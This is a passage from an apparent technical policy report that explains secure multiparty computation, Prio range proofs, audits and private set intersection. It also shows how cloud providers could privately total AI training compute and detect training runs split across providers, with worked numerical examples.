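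If four cloud providers used this scheme, three of them could not decrypt the fourth's figure even if they colluded. The earlier example with four servers has the same threshold, but here the providers would need only one machine to add the figures, and they would not have to trust it with them.

However, every provider must come back to help decrypt the total, whereas Boston's employers could submit their figures and leave. One lost key or refusal would block the result. The last provider to publish its partial decryption could also work out the total before the others, then decide whether to let them see it.

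Providers would also have to check what they were decrypting. If the server gave them A's message instead of the sum, their partial decryptions would expose A's figure. SCRAM's participants agreed to decrypt only the result. Cloud providers could also share the encrypted messages, so that each could repeat the addition before using its key.

A malicious company could attack even earlier, when the group sets up the common key. Suppose company 2 waits until company 1 has published 84, then publishes 91 instead of 175. The common key becomes 175, and company 2 can decrypt everything with its own secret key, 25. To prevent this, Asharov and colleagues have each participant prove that it knows the secret key that matches its public key, without revealing the secret key.

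### What the published counts revealed

The finding about network ports shows how a count can reveal private answers. Every company claimed to block unauthorized ports, so anyone who sees the total knows what each company answered. That answer was flattering, but a count of zero would have revealed that all of them lacked a basic defense.

Losses can leak in a similar way. In a later SCRAM study, companies could list up to five failed defenses for each incident, and the software divided the loss equally among them. If a defense failed only once and its share of the loss was $200,000, the incident must have cost between $200,000 and $1 million, depending on how many other defenses failed. Every other participant can rule itself out as the company that had the incident.

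SCRAM's main safeguard was to output only high-level statistics chosen in advance. The team acknowledged that with so few incidents, the results might reveal the size of a single loss. They hoped a larger sample would reduce this risk.

Two MIT theses supervised by members of the SCRAM team studied the problem further. In *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) looked for a way to protect counts when there are few contributors and users cannot tolerate much noise. Differential privacy did not suit those conditions, so Pence developed an alternative called deniable privacy.

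*Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024) showed that the platform's combined results revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. An attacker can treat each published total as a constraint on the hidden entries and search for entries that fit them all. Publishing more totals narrows the range of possible entries.

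Magrefty proposed two remedies for small groups. The first turns a number into yes-or-no questions and randomizes some of the answers. The second clusters similar values and publishes summaries of each cluster.

Neither randomized answers nor grouping similar values looks promising for four cloud providers. In a textbook version of randomized answers, each contributor tells the truth half the time and otherwise answers at random. With four providers, the estimated number whose true answer is yes has a standard error of 1.7, which makes it almost useless. With 84 contributors, the standard error is about 8, less than a tenth of the group. Grouping similar values would leave a provider much larger than the rest in a group by itself.

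### Larger groups and more statistics

SCRAM's developers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies. Many of the companies they approached had wanted to see the first results before contributing. A total of AI training across cloud providers would need every large provider from the start, because it would mean little with one of them missing.

The platform did reach that size with local governments, when Baral, Reynolds and colleagues used data from 83 municipalities in *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*. Even a group that large may have too few losses for a total to hide each one well. Weitzner (2024), in *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, puts the average municipality's chance of an incident at 1.6 percent a year. At that rate, the whole group would have one or two incidents a year. Large training runs may be similarly rare,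 so a total may hide any one run less well than the number of providers suggests.

Reynolds and colleagues studied 25 companies with combined revenue of $23 billion, slightly less than the average revenue of a single company in the first group. The 161 numbers in the results included the total loss, the loss attributed to each of 22 defenses, and the number of incidents in each of five size bands.

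Counting incidents by size requires only addition. For each incident, a company enters 1 in the column for its size band and 0 in the others, and the column totals give the distribution. Cloud providers could count training runs by size in the same way.

The study also published how many companies gave each of the four ratings for each defense. These counts contain all the answers without the company names, much like Estonia's separately sorted lists.

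As in Boston, nobody could inspect individual entries. Before accepting an upload, the software verified a checksum, a short code calculated from the data that can detect a damaged file but not a false figure.

### Totaling the banks' exposures

In an earlier paper, *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) argue that regulators lacked data that might have warned them of the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The insurer AIG had a huge position in credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and money market funds had lent heavily to Lehman Brothers by buying its bonds. AIG and Lehman did not have to report how much they had borrowed relative to their own capital, or how exposed they were to other firms.

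Financial firms guard this information closely because they rely on trade secrets more than patents. Abbe, Khandani and Lo therefore proposed publishing statistics for the whole industry, such as the combined leverage of hedge funds or the concentration of the credit default swap market.

Their protocol for sums needs no computing servers and has three steps:

1. Each bank sends a different random number to every other bank.
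2. Each bank takes its own figure, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts the ones it sent and publishes the result.
3. Anyone adds up the published results.

Their example has three banks with figures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and uses arithmetic modulo 3.

| | Figure | Received | Sent | Published, modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 + 0.3 | 1.4 + 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Bank 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 + 2.9 | 1.1 + 2.3 | 1.1 |
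| Bank 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 + 2.3 | 0.3 + 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Sum, modulo 3 | **0.6** | 1.1 | 1.1 | **0.6** |

Every random number appears once as a number received and once as a number sent, so they all cancel.

Bank 1 could try to learn more by taking the other banks' results and removing the random numbers it knows. It would be left with 0.8 for bank 2 and 2.7 for bank 3. These still contain the random numbers that banks 2 and 3 exchanged with each other, so bank 1 learns nothing from either one alone. Their sum modulo 3 is 0.5, the two banks' combined figure, which bank 1 could have found by subtracting its own 0.1 from the total.

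Abbe and colleagues prove this for semi-honest banks that do not collude. The protocol also holds up fairly well against collusion. If two of four banks pooled what they knew, they would learn only the other two banks' combined figure, because they would not know the random numbers those two had exchanged privately.

In a larger example, Abbe and colleagues used the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo in every quarter from June 1986 to December 2010. They allowed for up to $10 trillion per bank and so set the modulus at $30 trillion, which prevented the kind of overflow that later interrupted Boston's Pacesetters survey.

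In this demonstration, Abbe and colleagues used figures the Federal Reserve had already published and did all the calculations themselves. They showed that the arithmetic worked on realistic data, but not that rival banks would agree to take part or report honestly. They expected such schemes to spread quickly once one existed, but no bank regulator seems to have adopted theirs.

They also argued that banks would have little reason to lie if their own figures stayed private. But a bank may also care about the total. If high leverage across the industry would bring stricter rules, a bank could benefit from underreporting its own leverage, and a cloud provider worried about AI regulation would have the same incentive to underreport. Abbe and colleagues accept that regulators would still need inspections and penalties for false reports.

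### How a second statistic can undo the first

Abbe and colleagues write that nobody could work back from their measures to an individual institution's data. That claim is too strong for a small group, especially if it publishes more than one measure. They suggest running the protocol twice to compute a Herfindahl index, the standard measure of market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. The firms add up their figures in the first run and the squares of those figures in the second.

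In the earlier example, providers A, B, C and D used 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of training compute. The total is 100, so each figure is also a percentage share, and the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000.

Suppose A and D pool their figures. From the total, they know that B and C used 50 units between them, but B could have used anything from 0 to 50. The index gives them a second equation. They subtract their own squares, 1,600 and 100, from 3,000 and find that the squares of B's and C's figures add up to 1,300. Then

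(B + C)² = B² + C² + 2BC

2,500 = 1,300 + 2BC

BC = 600.

The only two numbers with a sum of 50 and a product of 600 are 30 and 20. A and D can't tell from the equations which provider has which figure, but they could probably guess from public information about B's and C's businesses.

Publishing the index means that one fewer firm has to pool its figures for the group to work out all the remaining firms' figures, though the group cannot tell which figure belongs to which firm.

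| Contributors | Total only | Total and index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |

With three contributors, one bank can work out the other two figures from the total and the sum of squares without colluding. In Abbe and colleagues' example, the squares add up to 0.14. Bank 1 subtracts its figure from the total and its square from the sum of squares, which leaves 0.5 and 0.13 for the other two banks. Their figures must be 0.2 and 0.3.

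The index also helps someone who cannot find exact figures. A can tell from the total alone only that each of the other three providers used between 0 and 60 units. Adding the index narrows this to between about 8 and 32. An outsider who knows only the total, the index and that there are four providers can tell that the largest has between 31 and 44 percent of the total.

Only coarse rounding of the index helps. If the providers round it to the nearest 10, A and D can still place the larger of the two hidden figures between 29.7 and 30.2. Rounding to the nearest 100 widens the range to between 25 and 32, but only because B and C are similar in size. If B and C had used 45 and 5 units, A and D could place the larger figure between 44.4 and 45.6 even if they knew the index only to within 50 points.

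Providers could instead publish the total every quarter and an index of annual compute once a year. A and D could then work out B's and C's annual figures, but not either firm's quarterly figures. Publishing only the index would reveal less, because A and D would need the total to turn their own figures into market shares, but the government would not get the total it wanted.

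## Prio: checking figures that nobody can see

MPC computes correctly on whatever the contributors enter, so a false figure gives a false total. Abbe, Khandani and Lo relied on inspectors and penalties to deal with false reports from banks. Cryptography can do a small part of the inspectors' job by letting a contributor prove that a hidden figure lies within an allowed range. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system built around such proofs to collect statistics from large numbers of phones, cars and browsers. In one of its examples, a car cannot report a speed of 100,000 km/h if the allowed range is 0 to 200.

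### A figure written in bits

Suppose the four cloud providers agree that every figure must lie between 0 and 63 units. Six binary digits (bits) can represent exactly those numbers. Provider D used 10 units, which is 8 + 2, so its bits are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. D splits the figure and each bit into two shares, one for each of two servers, using the prime number 1,009 as the modulus.

| | Value | Server 1 | Server 2 |
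|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 10 | 412 | 607 |
| Bit worth 32 | 0 | 155 | 854 |
| Bit worth 16 | 0 | 730 | 279 |
| Bit worth 8 | 1 | 391 | 619 |
| Bit worth 4 | 0 | 268 | 741 |
| Bit worth 2 | 1 | 904 | 106 |
| Bit worth 1 | 0 | 77 | 932 |

The servers first check that the bits match the figure. Each server multiplies its shares of the bits by 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, adds the results and subtracts its share of the figure. Server 1 gets 115 and server 2 gets 894. They exchange these numbers, which add up to 1,009. That equals 0 in this arithmetic, so the bits match.

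They must also check that every bit really is 0 or 1. Otherwise D could enter 500 by claiming that its last "bit" was 490. A number *b* is 0 or 1 exactly when *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, and 490 × 489 is 477 modulo 1,009. (The modulus has to be prime for this test. Modulo 1,000, 376 × 375 also comes to 0, so 376 would pass as a bit.)

This check multiplies hidden numbers, which took several rounds of messages in the Estonian system. In Prio, the contributor does the multiplying, since it knows its own bits, and the servers spot-check the result. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes a version that, simplified to a single bit, has four steps:

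1. D picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3. It draws a straight line *f* that equals 5 at *t* = 0 and the bit at *t* = 1, and a line *g* that equals 3 at *t* = 0 and the bit minus 1 at *t* = 1. For a bit of 1, *f* = 5 − 4*t* and *g* = 3 − 3*t*.
2. D multiplies them to get *h* = 15 − 27*t* + 12*t*², which is 0 at *t* = 1 if the bit is genuine. It sends the servers shares of 5, 3 and *h*.
3. The servers pick a random point other than 1, say *t* = 10. Each works out its shares of *f*, *g* and *h* there, and they exchange them.
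4. They find −35, −27 and 945. Since −35 × −27 = 945, they accept the bit.

The servers can't learn the bit from the −35, because it also depends on D's random 5. If the bit were 490, *f* × *g* would not be 0 at *t* = 1. The servers require *h* to be 0 there, so D would have to send a curve that differs from *f* × *g*, and two different curves of this kind meet at only a few points. With all six bits in one proof, a cheat would pass at no more than 12 of the 1,002 points the servers can choose from. Real systems use a much larger modulus, and with one of about 2¹²⁸, the chance of passing is negligible.

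Contributors can prove other relations the same way, for instance that one hidden number is the square of another. The providers would need that proof to publish a concentration index.

### One honest server or two

Prio keeps a contributor's figure private as long as one server is honest, even if the other breaks the rules, but the total is reliable only if both are honest. A dishonest server can misreport its sum, as in the earlier four-server example. It can also make an honest contributor's figure fail the check, so that the servers discard it.

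If the servers rejected enough submissions, the total would include only one honest contributor's value and could reveal it. The Prio paper suggests that the servers wait to publish until they have heard from many registered contributors. Four cloud providers are too few for this to protect them, but they would notice at once if the servers had left one of them out.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh chose not to protect the total against dishonest servers, because that would weaken privacy. If *s* servers can produce a correct total despite *k* cheating servers, the figures can stay private against at most *s* − *k* − 1 colluding servers. With four servers, tolerating one cheating server lowers that limit from three to two. Cloud providers could avoid this loss of privacy by using a protocol that simply stops when it detects cheating, since they can easily rerun a quarterly sum.

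Prio's main advance was speed. In a test with five servers around the world, it was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, while a system using conventional proofs was 267 times slower. The difference matters when the data comes from millions of phones. With only four providers, the slower proofs could also be used, which gives the providers more choice about what to prove.

### Phones and browsers

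Prio's largest documented use came during the Covid-19 pandemic. Apple and Google had built phone software that warned people who had been near someone infected. Health authorities wanted to know, among other things, how many warnings people received, but the software kept that information on each phone. From late 2020, phones whose owners agreed sent the information to five organizations in a form that none of them could read alone.

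| Organization | Role | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Checked that reports came from genuine phones | Encrypted shares they could not open |
| Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit | Ran one computing server | One share of each report |
| National Cancer Institute, a US government agency | Ran the other computing server | The other share |
| MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor | Added the two servers' sums for health authorities | Totals |

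By mid-2021, ISRG had processed more than two billion metrics from phones in eleven states and Washington, D.C. *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA* (Hankus, 2023) reports an eventual total of 61.9 billion data points, with 16 American and five foreign jurisdictions taking part. Apple and Google shut down the warning system in September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

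The organizations also kept the two servers on different clouds, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, to prevent anyone from reassembling the shares (Geoghegan 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). But a program on Amazon's cloud needed four exchanges of credentials to fetch a file from Google's, and a mistake in setting these up could have left a security hole. Testing was also difficult because a corrupted intermediate result looks just like a correct one.

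Google was more involved in this arrangement than the table suggests. It checked the reports from Android phones, supplied reference code for the servers and rented out the cloud that one server ran on. Phone users might accept that, since Google had little use for their individual warning counts. In a compute survey, the other providers would not want Amazon's and Google's machines to hold the two sets of shares. ISRG could be a suitable outside host, though it has taken money from Google and Facebook to develop its service, and the survey's organizers would have to decide whether that matters.

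The phones also added noise by flipping each bit with a probability of about 1 in 3,000. With 100,000 phones, the standard error of a count is about six. Apple and Google calculate that mixing 100,000 reports lowers epsilon from 8 to less than 0.84, with a one-in-100,000 allowance for failure. With 10,000 phones and the same allowance, epsilon stays at about 8, so mixing would not help a group of four providers.

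Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced its own use of Prio in October 2023. It wanted to know, for example, whether a particular website had suddenly become slow, without learning who had visited it. Pitman (2023), in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, describes one server run by ISRG and another run by Mozilla. Like the women's workforce council in Boston, Mozilla both holds one share of every report and receives the total. In *Built for Privacy* (2023), Mozilla relies on ISRG's reputation to prevent collusion, even if Mozilla itself tried to persuade ISRG to cheat. Neither announcement gives the number of browsers that would take part. Mozilla's *Data Collection*, a guide for Firefox developers, lists the system among the approved ways to gather sensitive data.

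### Standards still in draft

Two documents would let different organizations' Prio software work together. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography, including Prio3, an updated and faster version of Prio. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how contributors, servers and analysts communicate.

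Neither document appears to be final as of early December 2026. The cryptographic document reached its 22nd draft on August 14. It has the consensus of its research group and was going through late editorial changes, but it is due to be published as an informational document, not a formal standard. The communication protocol reached its 19th draft on July 6. Before the 18th draft in May, its editors told the IETF, which sets internet standards, that they hoped to resume the working group's last call for comments.

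Four cloud providers could agree to use the same software without waiting for either document. The main benefit of a finished standard would be code that outsiders had already examined.

### A false 60 passes the test

A range proof check accepts a false 60 as well as a true 10, since both fit in six bits. Suppose D enters 60 instead of 10 and the other providers report honestly. The public total becomes 40 + 30 + 20 + 60 = 150. D knows it added 50, so it subtracts 50 and gets the true total, 100. The government overestimates the industry's total by 50%, and A concludes that its rivals used 110 units when they used 60.

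Narrowing the range would not help much. The upper limit has to be high enough for the largest provider, so the smallest has the most room to exaggerate. With a limit of 63, A can add 23 units to its figure and D can add 53. Separate limits for each provider would be tighter, but publishing them would show roughly how big each provider is. An upper limit also would not stop a provider from entering 0.

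*Non-cooperative computation* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2005) studies when self-interested parties will tell the truth to a center that computes something for all of them. In its model, each party wants above all to know the right answer, and then prefers that the others get it wrong. One example is parity, or whether an even number of parties hold a 1. A party that lies about its own bit reverses the announced answer, and can privately reverse it again to get the right one. Lying about a majority vote is riskier, because the liar usually cannot tell whether its lie changed the result.

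They call a function reversible if some party can always undo its own lie in this way, and prove that telling the truth is then not that party's best response to honest partners. Their theorems cover only yes-or-no inputs and answers. But parity is addition modulo 2, and D's trick is the same with larger numbers, so a compute total probably has the same problem.

Lying can backfire if others also lie. Suppose A enters 20 instead of 40 in the same quarter. The total is then 130, from which D deduces 80 and A deduces 150, both wrong. This risk may deter a provider that suspects its rivals of lying, but it does not give the government an accurate total.

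Shoham and Tennenholtz also considered paying parties to be truthful. When the function is reversible, payments cannot make parties truthful if their inputs are statistically independent. Even tiny payments can if the inputs are correlated, because the center can reward a party for a report that fits well with everyone else's. Providers' figures probably rise and fall together, but whoever set the payments would need to know how closely, and a payment that depends on the other reports would reveal something about them.

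Computing a different statistic would remove the temptation to misreport. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that, with independent inputs, parties will truthfully compute the second-largest figure, or any other rank except the largest and smallest. Among four cloud providers, that would reveal one provider's exact figure without giving the government the total.

The motive assumed in the model, misleading rivals, may be weak in practice, since a cloud provider probably cares more about regulation or its investors. McGrew, Porter and Shoham extend the theory to parties that also want to hide their own inputs and learn others', which is closer to how providers would behave. Whatever its motive, a provider can lie about its figure and still learn the true total if the others are honest.

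### Sealed figures and random audits

Deterring lies requires evidence from outside the computation. Providers could start by committing to their figures. Provider D, for example, would publish a code calculated from its figure and a secret random number. The code does not reveal the figure, but D cannot later produce a different figure that fits it.

One common type, the Pedersen commitment, can also be added up. Provider *i* with figure *x*ᵢ and random number *r*ᵢ publishes

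*C*ᵢ = *u*^(*x*ᵢ) × *v*^(*r*ᵢ),

where *u* and *v* are public numbers and the arithmetic uses a large fixed modulus. Multiplying the four codes gives a commitment to the sum of the four figures. If the servers add up the random numbers as well as the figures, anyone can check the published total against the codes. This exposes a server that alters the sum, and a provider that seals 10 but enters 60. It does not expose a provider that seals 60 and enters 60.

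A public lottery could pick one provider to audit each quarter, after all four have published their codes. The chosen provider would open its envelope to an auditor and show the records behind the figure. If audits always uncover a lie, a provider that lies once has a 25 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty must be more than four times what it gains to deter lying. A provider that lies every quarter for a year has a 68 percent chance of being caught.

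The auditor has to see the provider's raw figure, along with records that may identify customers. An auditor that served every provider would gradually learn a good deal about the whole industry. Providers could reduce this risk by using separate accounting firms, much as WSTS divides chip companies among its agents.

They could also reveal less in each audit by sealing many small entries, such as one for each cluster and day, and letting the auditor open a few at random. Suppose D claims 60 units when it used 10, and its entries are equal in size. Five-sixths of them are then false, and three opened at random would all be genuine only about once in 216 audits.

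Sampling entries does not catch underreporting, though. If D leaves out half its training runs, every entry the auditor opens is still genuine. To find the missing runs, the auditor would need a reliable list of machines and would have to ask for the entries that belong to each one.

### Meters, chips and electricity

Automatic meters could supply the entries. In the Covid system, Apple and Google accepted a report only if the phone proved cryptographically that it was genuine. Similarly, an AI server could contain a meter that counts operations and signs each reading with a key the provider cannot extract. D could then prove to the computing servers that its figure is the sum of its signed readings, without showing the readings to anyone outside D.

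The signature shows which meter produced a reading, but not that the meter was accurate or that every machine had one. Barnes and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to assume contributors are honest if their software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that its owner cannot easily tamper with. This assumption is easier to make about phone owners than about cloud companies, which have their own hardware engineers. Google and Amazon also design some of their own AI chips, so they would be vouching for the security of their own hardware. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the equipment, even if they never saw the usage data.

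Chip purchases put an upper limit on a provider's figure without relying on the provider's word. Suppose the chips D has bought could perform at most 25 units of training in a quarter. The chipmaker could split that 25 into shares and send one to each of the two servers, which would subtract its share of D's figure from it. D would then prove that the hidden difference lies between 0 and 63, the range that fits in six bits. If D reports its true figure of 10, the difference is 15, which passes. If D falsely reports 60, the difference is −35, or 974 modulo 1,009, which is too large to fit.

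Only the chipmaker and D would see D's limit, and the chipmaker already knows what it sold. But a false figure of 20 would still pass the check, and sales records leave out chips that D designed itself, rented, or bought through someone else.

Electricity use can cast doubt on figures that are too low as well as too high. A data center that drew nearly full power all quarter was presumably running large workloads, so a provider that reported no training there would have to explain what they were. Checking the explanation would require each site's power records and a description of its other work, which together reveal much of what the provider wanted to keep private. Even then, the provider could say that the machines had been running finished models for customers, and the power records could not disprove it.

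## A design for cloud providers

No group of cloud providers has jointly computed its total training compute, so any complete design has to combine parts that worked elsewhere. The accounting can come from Heim and colleagues, the secret sharing from the Boston and Estonian surveys, and the way to seal each firm's figures from the methods for checking hidden inputs. The providers will do much of the work before any cryptography, when they agree on what to count.

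### What goes into a provider's figure

A training run is all the computing that goes into one model, however many jobs, accounts or data centers the customer uses. It includes later fine-tuning, as in the proposed American rule. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks like ordinary use. Providers should count those operations if they are part of a training job. A customer who fine-tunes someone else's published model starts a new run, with the count at zero.

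When a run lasts several months, each quarter's figure includes only the operations performed in that quarter.

Providers also need a size cutoff, since small jobs are numerous and hard to recognize. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, suggest tracking workloads above about 10²⁴ operations. This is a hundredth of the American threshold, set low because a customer can combine several smaller jobs into one large run.

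The providers must then decide who counts which machines.

| Case | Who counts it |
|---|---|
| A customer trains on rented machines | The provider that operates the machines |
| A provider trains its own model | That provider, under the same rules |
| Provider A leases machines from provider B and rents them out | B, while A leaves them out |
| A company trains on its own private cluster | The company, if it agrees to contribute |

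If A leases machines from B and rents them to customers, both companies could count the same chips unless there is a rule for leased machines. It makes sense for B, the operator, to count them, because an auditor can compare B's figure with its chip purchases and electricity use. But B may not know what A's customers are doing, so A would have to tell B, a competitor, which hours were used for training.

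A provider's own training is harder to check than a customer's. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape reporting by labeling its computing use as internal. They also warn that when the developer and the data center belong to the same company, no independent party has a reason to correct a false report. They suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for these cases.

Private clusters could be the biggest gap in the total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud billing records as usable for monitoring today, but notes that they do not cover companies' own machines. If Meta declined to take part, the providers could still publish a total for the cloud, but they should not describe it as industry-wide.

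### From chip-hours to operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has used. In its simplest form, the provider multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × seconds × rated speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually reach. Take a customer who uses 20,000 chips for 60 days, with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40 percent utilization. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the run takes

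20,000 × 5,184,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The billing records show the number of chips and the hours. The other two numbers depend more on judgment. At 30 percent utilization the same run would total 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50 percent it would total 5.2 × 10²⁵.

The rated speed matters as much. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, which implies a speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. If each chip were rated at 10¹⁵ instead, the calculated total for the same cluster would be nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶. Chips also run faster with less precise number formats, so the providers would need a common table of speeds for each chip and format.

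Providers can measure utilization from on-chip counters, memory traffic or power use. Some already collect this data to maintain their machines, but it is harder to get when customers install all their own software. Where no measurement exists, every provider should use the same default, so that differences between their figures at least reflect differences in use.

Providers must also separate training from other workloads. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers had generated most of the test workloads themselves. Seferis and Fist propose a simpler rule. A workload counts as training if the customer declares it, or if its operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines all exceed set limits. A workload that exceeds only some of the limits is "potentially training" and should be investigated.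 For a quarterly statistic, the provider could ask the customer about these workloads and leave out any that remain doubtful, which would make the total a slight underestimate.

Raw operation counts are too large for the usual 64-bit arithmetic, in which 10²⁶ would wrap around to about 1.6 × 10¹⁹. Counting in units of 10²⁰ operations solves this. The 20,000-chip run becomes 414,720 units, and even an industry total of 10²⁸ operations is only 100 million units.

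### A run split among three providers

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days from each of three providers and uses all of them to train one model. Training takes 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the American threshold of 10²⁶, but each provider sees only 4.1 × 10²⁵. If the providers add up the number of runs each has seen above the threshold, they get zero.

This is compute structuring, and adding local counts more securely with MPC cannot fix it. A total of all operations would include the 1.24 × 10²⁶ if the cutoff were low enough, but the total would be the same if three unrelated customers had each trained a smaller model.

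The customer can split the run by training partway at one provider and then moving the unfinished model to the next. Seferis and Fist consider this the easiest method because the training hardly changes. The customer can also train at all three providers at once, but then the sites have to exchange updates.

Seferis and Fist think this traffic would reveal the customer. The experiments they cite reduced it about 500-fold, but used only four servers with eight chips each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expresses less confidence, noting that the developers of the model INTELLECT-1 synchronized their machines over the internet only once every 38 minutes, and that others could wait longer to hide the pattern. Neither work tests detection on real cloud workloads.

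Heim and colleagues offer another reason for reassurance. Compute grows tenfold from one generation of models to the next, so a developer would have to split a new model's training among more than ten providers to keep each share below a threshold set just above today's models. Few providers have the capacity for this. The argument works for a run far above the threshold, but a run that exceeds it by only a quarter could be hidden by splitting it among three providers.

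### Matching customers without sharing lists

To find a training run split across providers, someone has to add up each customer's use at all of them. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body, using identifiers instead of customers' names. But so few companies can afford such runs that the identifiers would do little to hide who they are. Providers could instead use a private join, a form of MPC that matches records from several lists without showing the lists to anyone.

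*On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes a version that Google uses to measure how much people spend after seeing an advertisement. One company knows who saw the advertisement and the other knows who bought what. Each encrypts the identifiers on both lists with its own key, using a cipher in which the order of encryption doesn't matter, so a person who appears on both lists gets the same doubly encrypted code on each. The companies can then add up the matching purchases while the amounts stay encrypted.

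Google's method would miss the split run because it compares two lists at a time, and any two of the three providers together ran only 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A join that keeps only records that appear in every list, like the one in *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025), would also miss it if a fourth provider that had never dealt with the customer took part.

Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, look for items that appear on at least a chosen number of lists. Their items are internet addresses that have contacted several institutions, which suggests an attack. With a minimum of three lists, the method works like this for cloud customers:

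1. The providers share a secret key, which turns each customer's identifier into two numbers, say 417 and 52.
2. Provider number *i* calculates 417*i* + 52*i*², modulo 1,009, and sends the result to a central machine. Providers 1, 2 and 3 send 469, 33 and 710.
3. The central machine tries every combination of three results. For these it calculates 3 × 469 − 3 × 33 + 710 = 2,018, which is 0 modulo 1,009.

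Three values from the same curve always give 0, while values for different customers give 0 only about once in 1,009 tries (and almost never with a realistic modulus). The central machine can detect that three providers share a customer but cannot identify the customer, because it lacks the key.

A match says nothing about how much compute the customer used. Lowering the minimum to two lists would also flag every developer that uses two clouds for ordinary reasons. A regulator would get a more useful answer from a general MPC system with four steps:

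1. Each provider lists the customers that used more than 10²⁴ operations for possible training in the last 18 months, which Seferis and Fist take as the longest a developer would spend on a model.
2. It splits each customer's identifier and operation count into shares and sends them to the servers.
3. The servers compare the hidden identifiers and add up the counts that match.
4. They compare each sum with 10²⁶ and reveal only the customers above it.

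Comparing hidden numbers takes more computation than adding them, but each provider's list would be short, perhaps a few dozen customers. Arpaci and colleagues matched lists from 33 institutions, with up to 144,045 addresses each, in 170 seconds.

The identifiers would be a bigger problem. All providers must use the same one for the same customer, which requires identity checks like those banks carry out. Egan and Heim proposed such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). A customer could still rent from each provider through a different subsidiary, so the providers would have to trace each account to its ultimate owner. If one provider lists the parent company and another lists the subsidiary, the join won't match their records. The join would also miss training that the customer disguises as other work, as *Detecting Hidden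 ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out.

False entries create another risk. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that participants can enter items they don't have, even in protocols that resist malicious parties. Provider D could claim that a company it suspects is a rival's customer had used 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations on D's machines. If the system flagged the company, D would know that the company had used at least 10²⁴ operations elsewhere. Sending the results only to the regulator would prevent D from learning this.

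Even a correct match is only a lead, because a customer may have trained three separate models. The join is also much more intrusive than a total, because it searches every large customer's records each quarter to produce names. It would need its own legal authority, and providers should keep it separate from the statistic so that a dispute over one does not delay the other.

### Who has to be trusted

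The main choice in computing the total is who runs the servers. Cybernetica's *The Many Flavors of Multiparty Computation* describes the split between protocols that need an honest majority and those that don't as arguably the most important in the field. The table compares four arrangements from provider A's point of view.

| Arrangement | A's figure stays private if | If a server reports a wrong sum | If a server fails |
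|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside bodies | At least one is honest | Nobody notices without an added check | No total until it returns |
| Three servers with an honest majority | At least two are honest | Some protocols detect it | The other two can finish, with suitable shares |
| Every provider runs a server | A's own server is honest | An added check stops the computation | No total until it returns |
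| One hardware enclave | The chip, its maker and the code are sound | The approved code should prevent it | Another enclave can start again |

Having two outside bodies compute the total would require the least work from the providers. As in Boston, each company could submit its figure and do nothing more. But the rival providers and the government would have to agree on two bodies that they all trusted not to collude with each other.

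Three servers can compare hidden numbers quickly, which would suit the private join. But like the Estonian system, this setup is vulnerable if two operators collude.

If every provider runs a server, ordinary additive sharing protects A's shares even when everyone else colludes, but a server can still misreport its sum.

### Tags that expose a wrong sum

*Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues) introduced the protocol now known as SPDZ, which detects wrong sums even if all but one of the servers are malicious. It attaches a tag to every hidden number, equal to the number multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold the number, the tag and the key only as shares.

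In the four-provider example the total is 100. If the key is 123 and the modulus is 1,009, the tag is 12,300, which comes to 192. The shares might look like this:

| | A | B | C | D | Value, modulo 1,009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 500 | 211 | 77 | 344 | 123 |
| Total | 412 | 305 | 690 | 711 | 100 |
| Tag | 250 | 863 | 94 | 1,003 | 192 |

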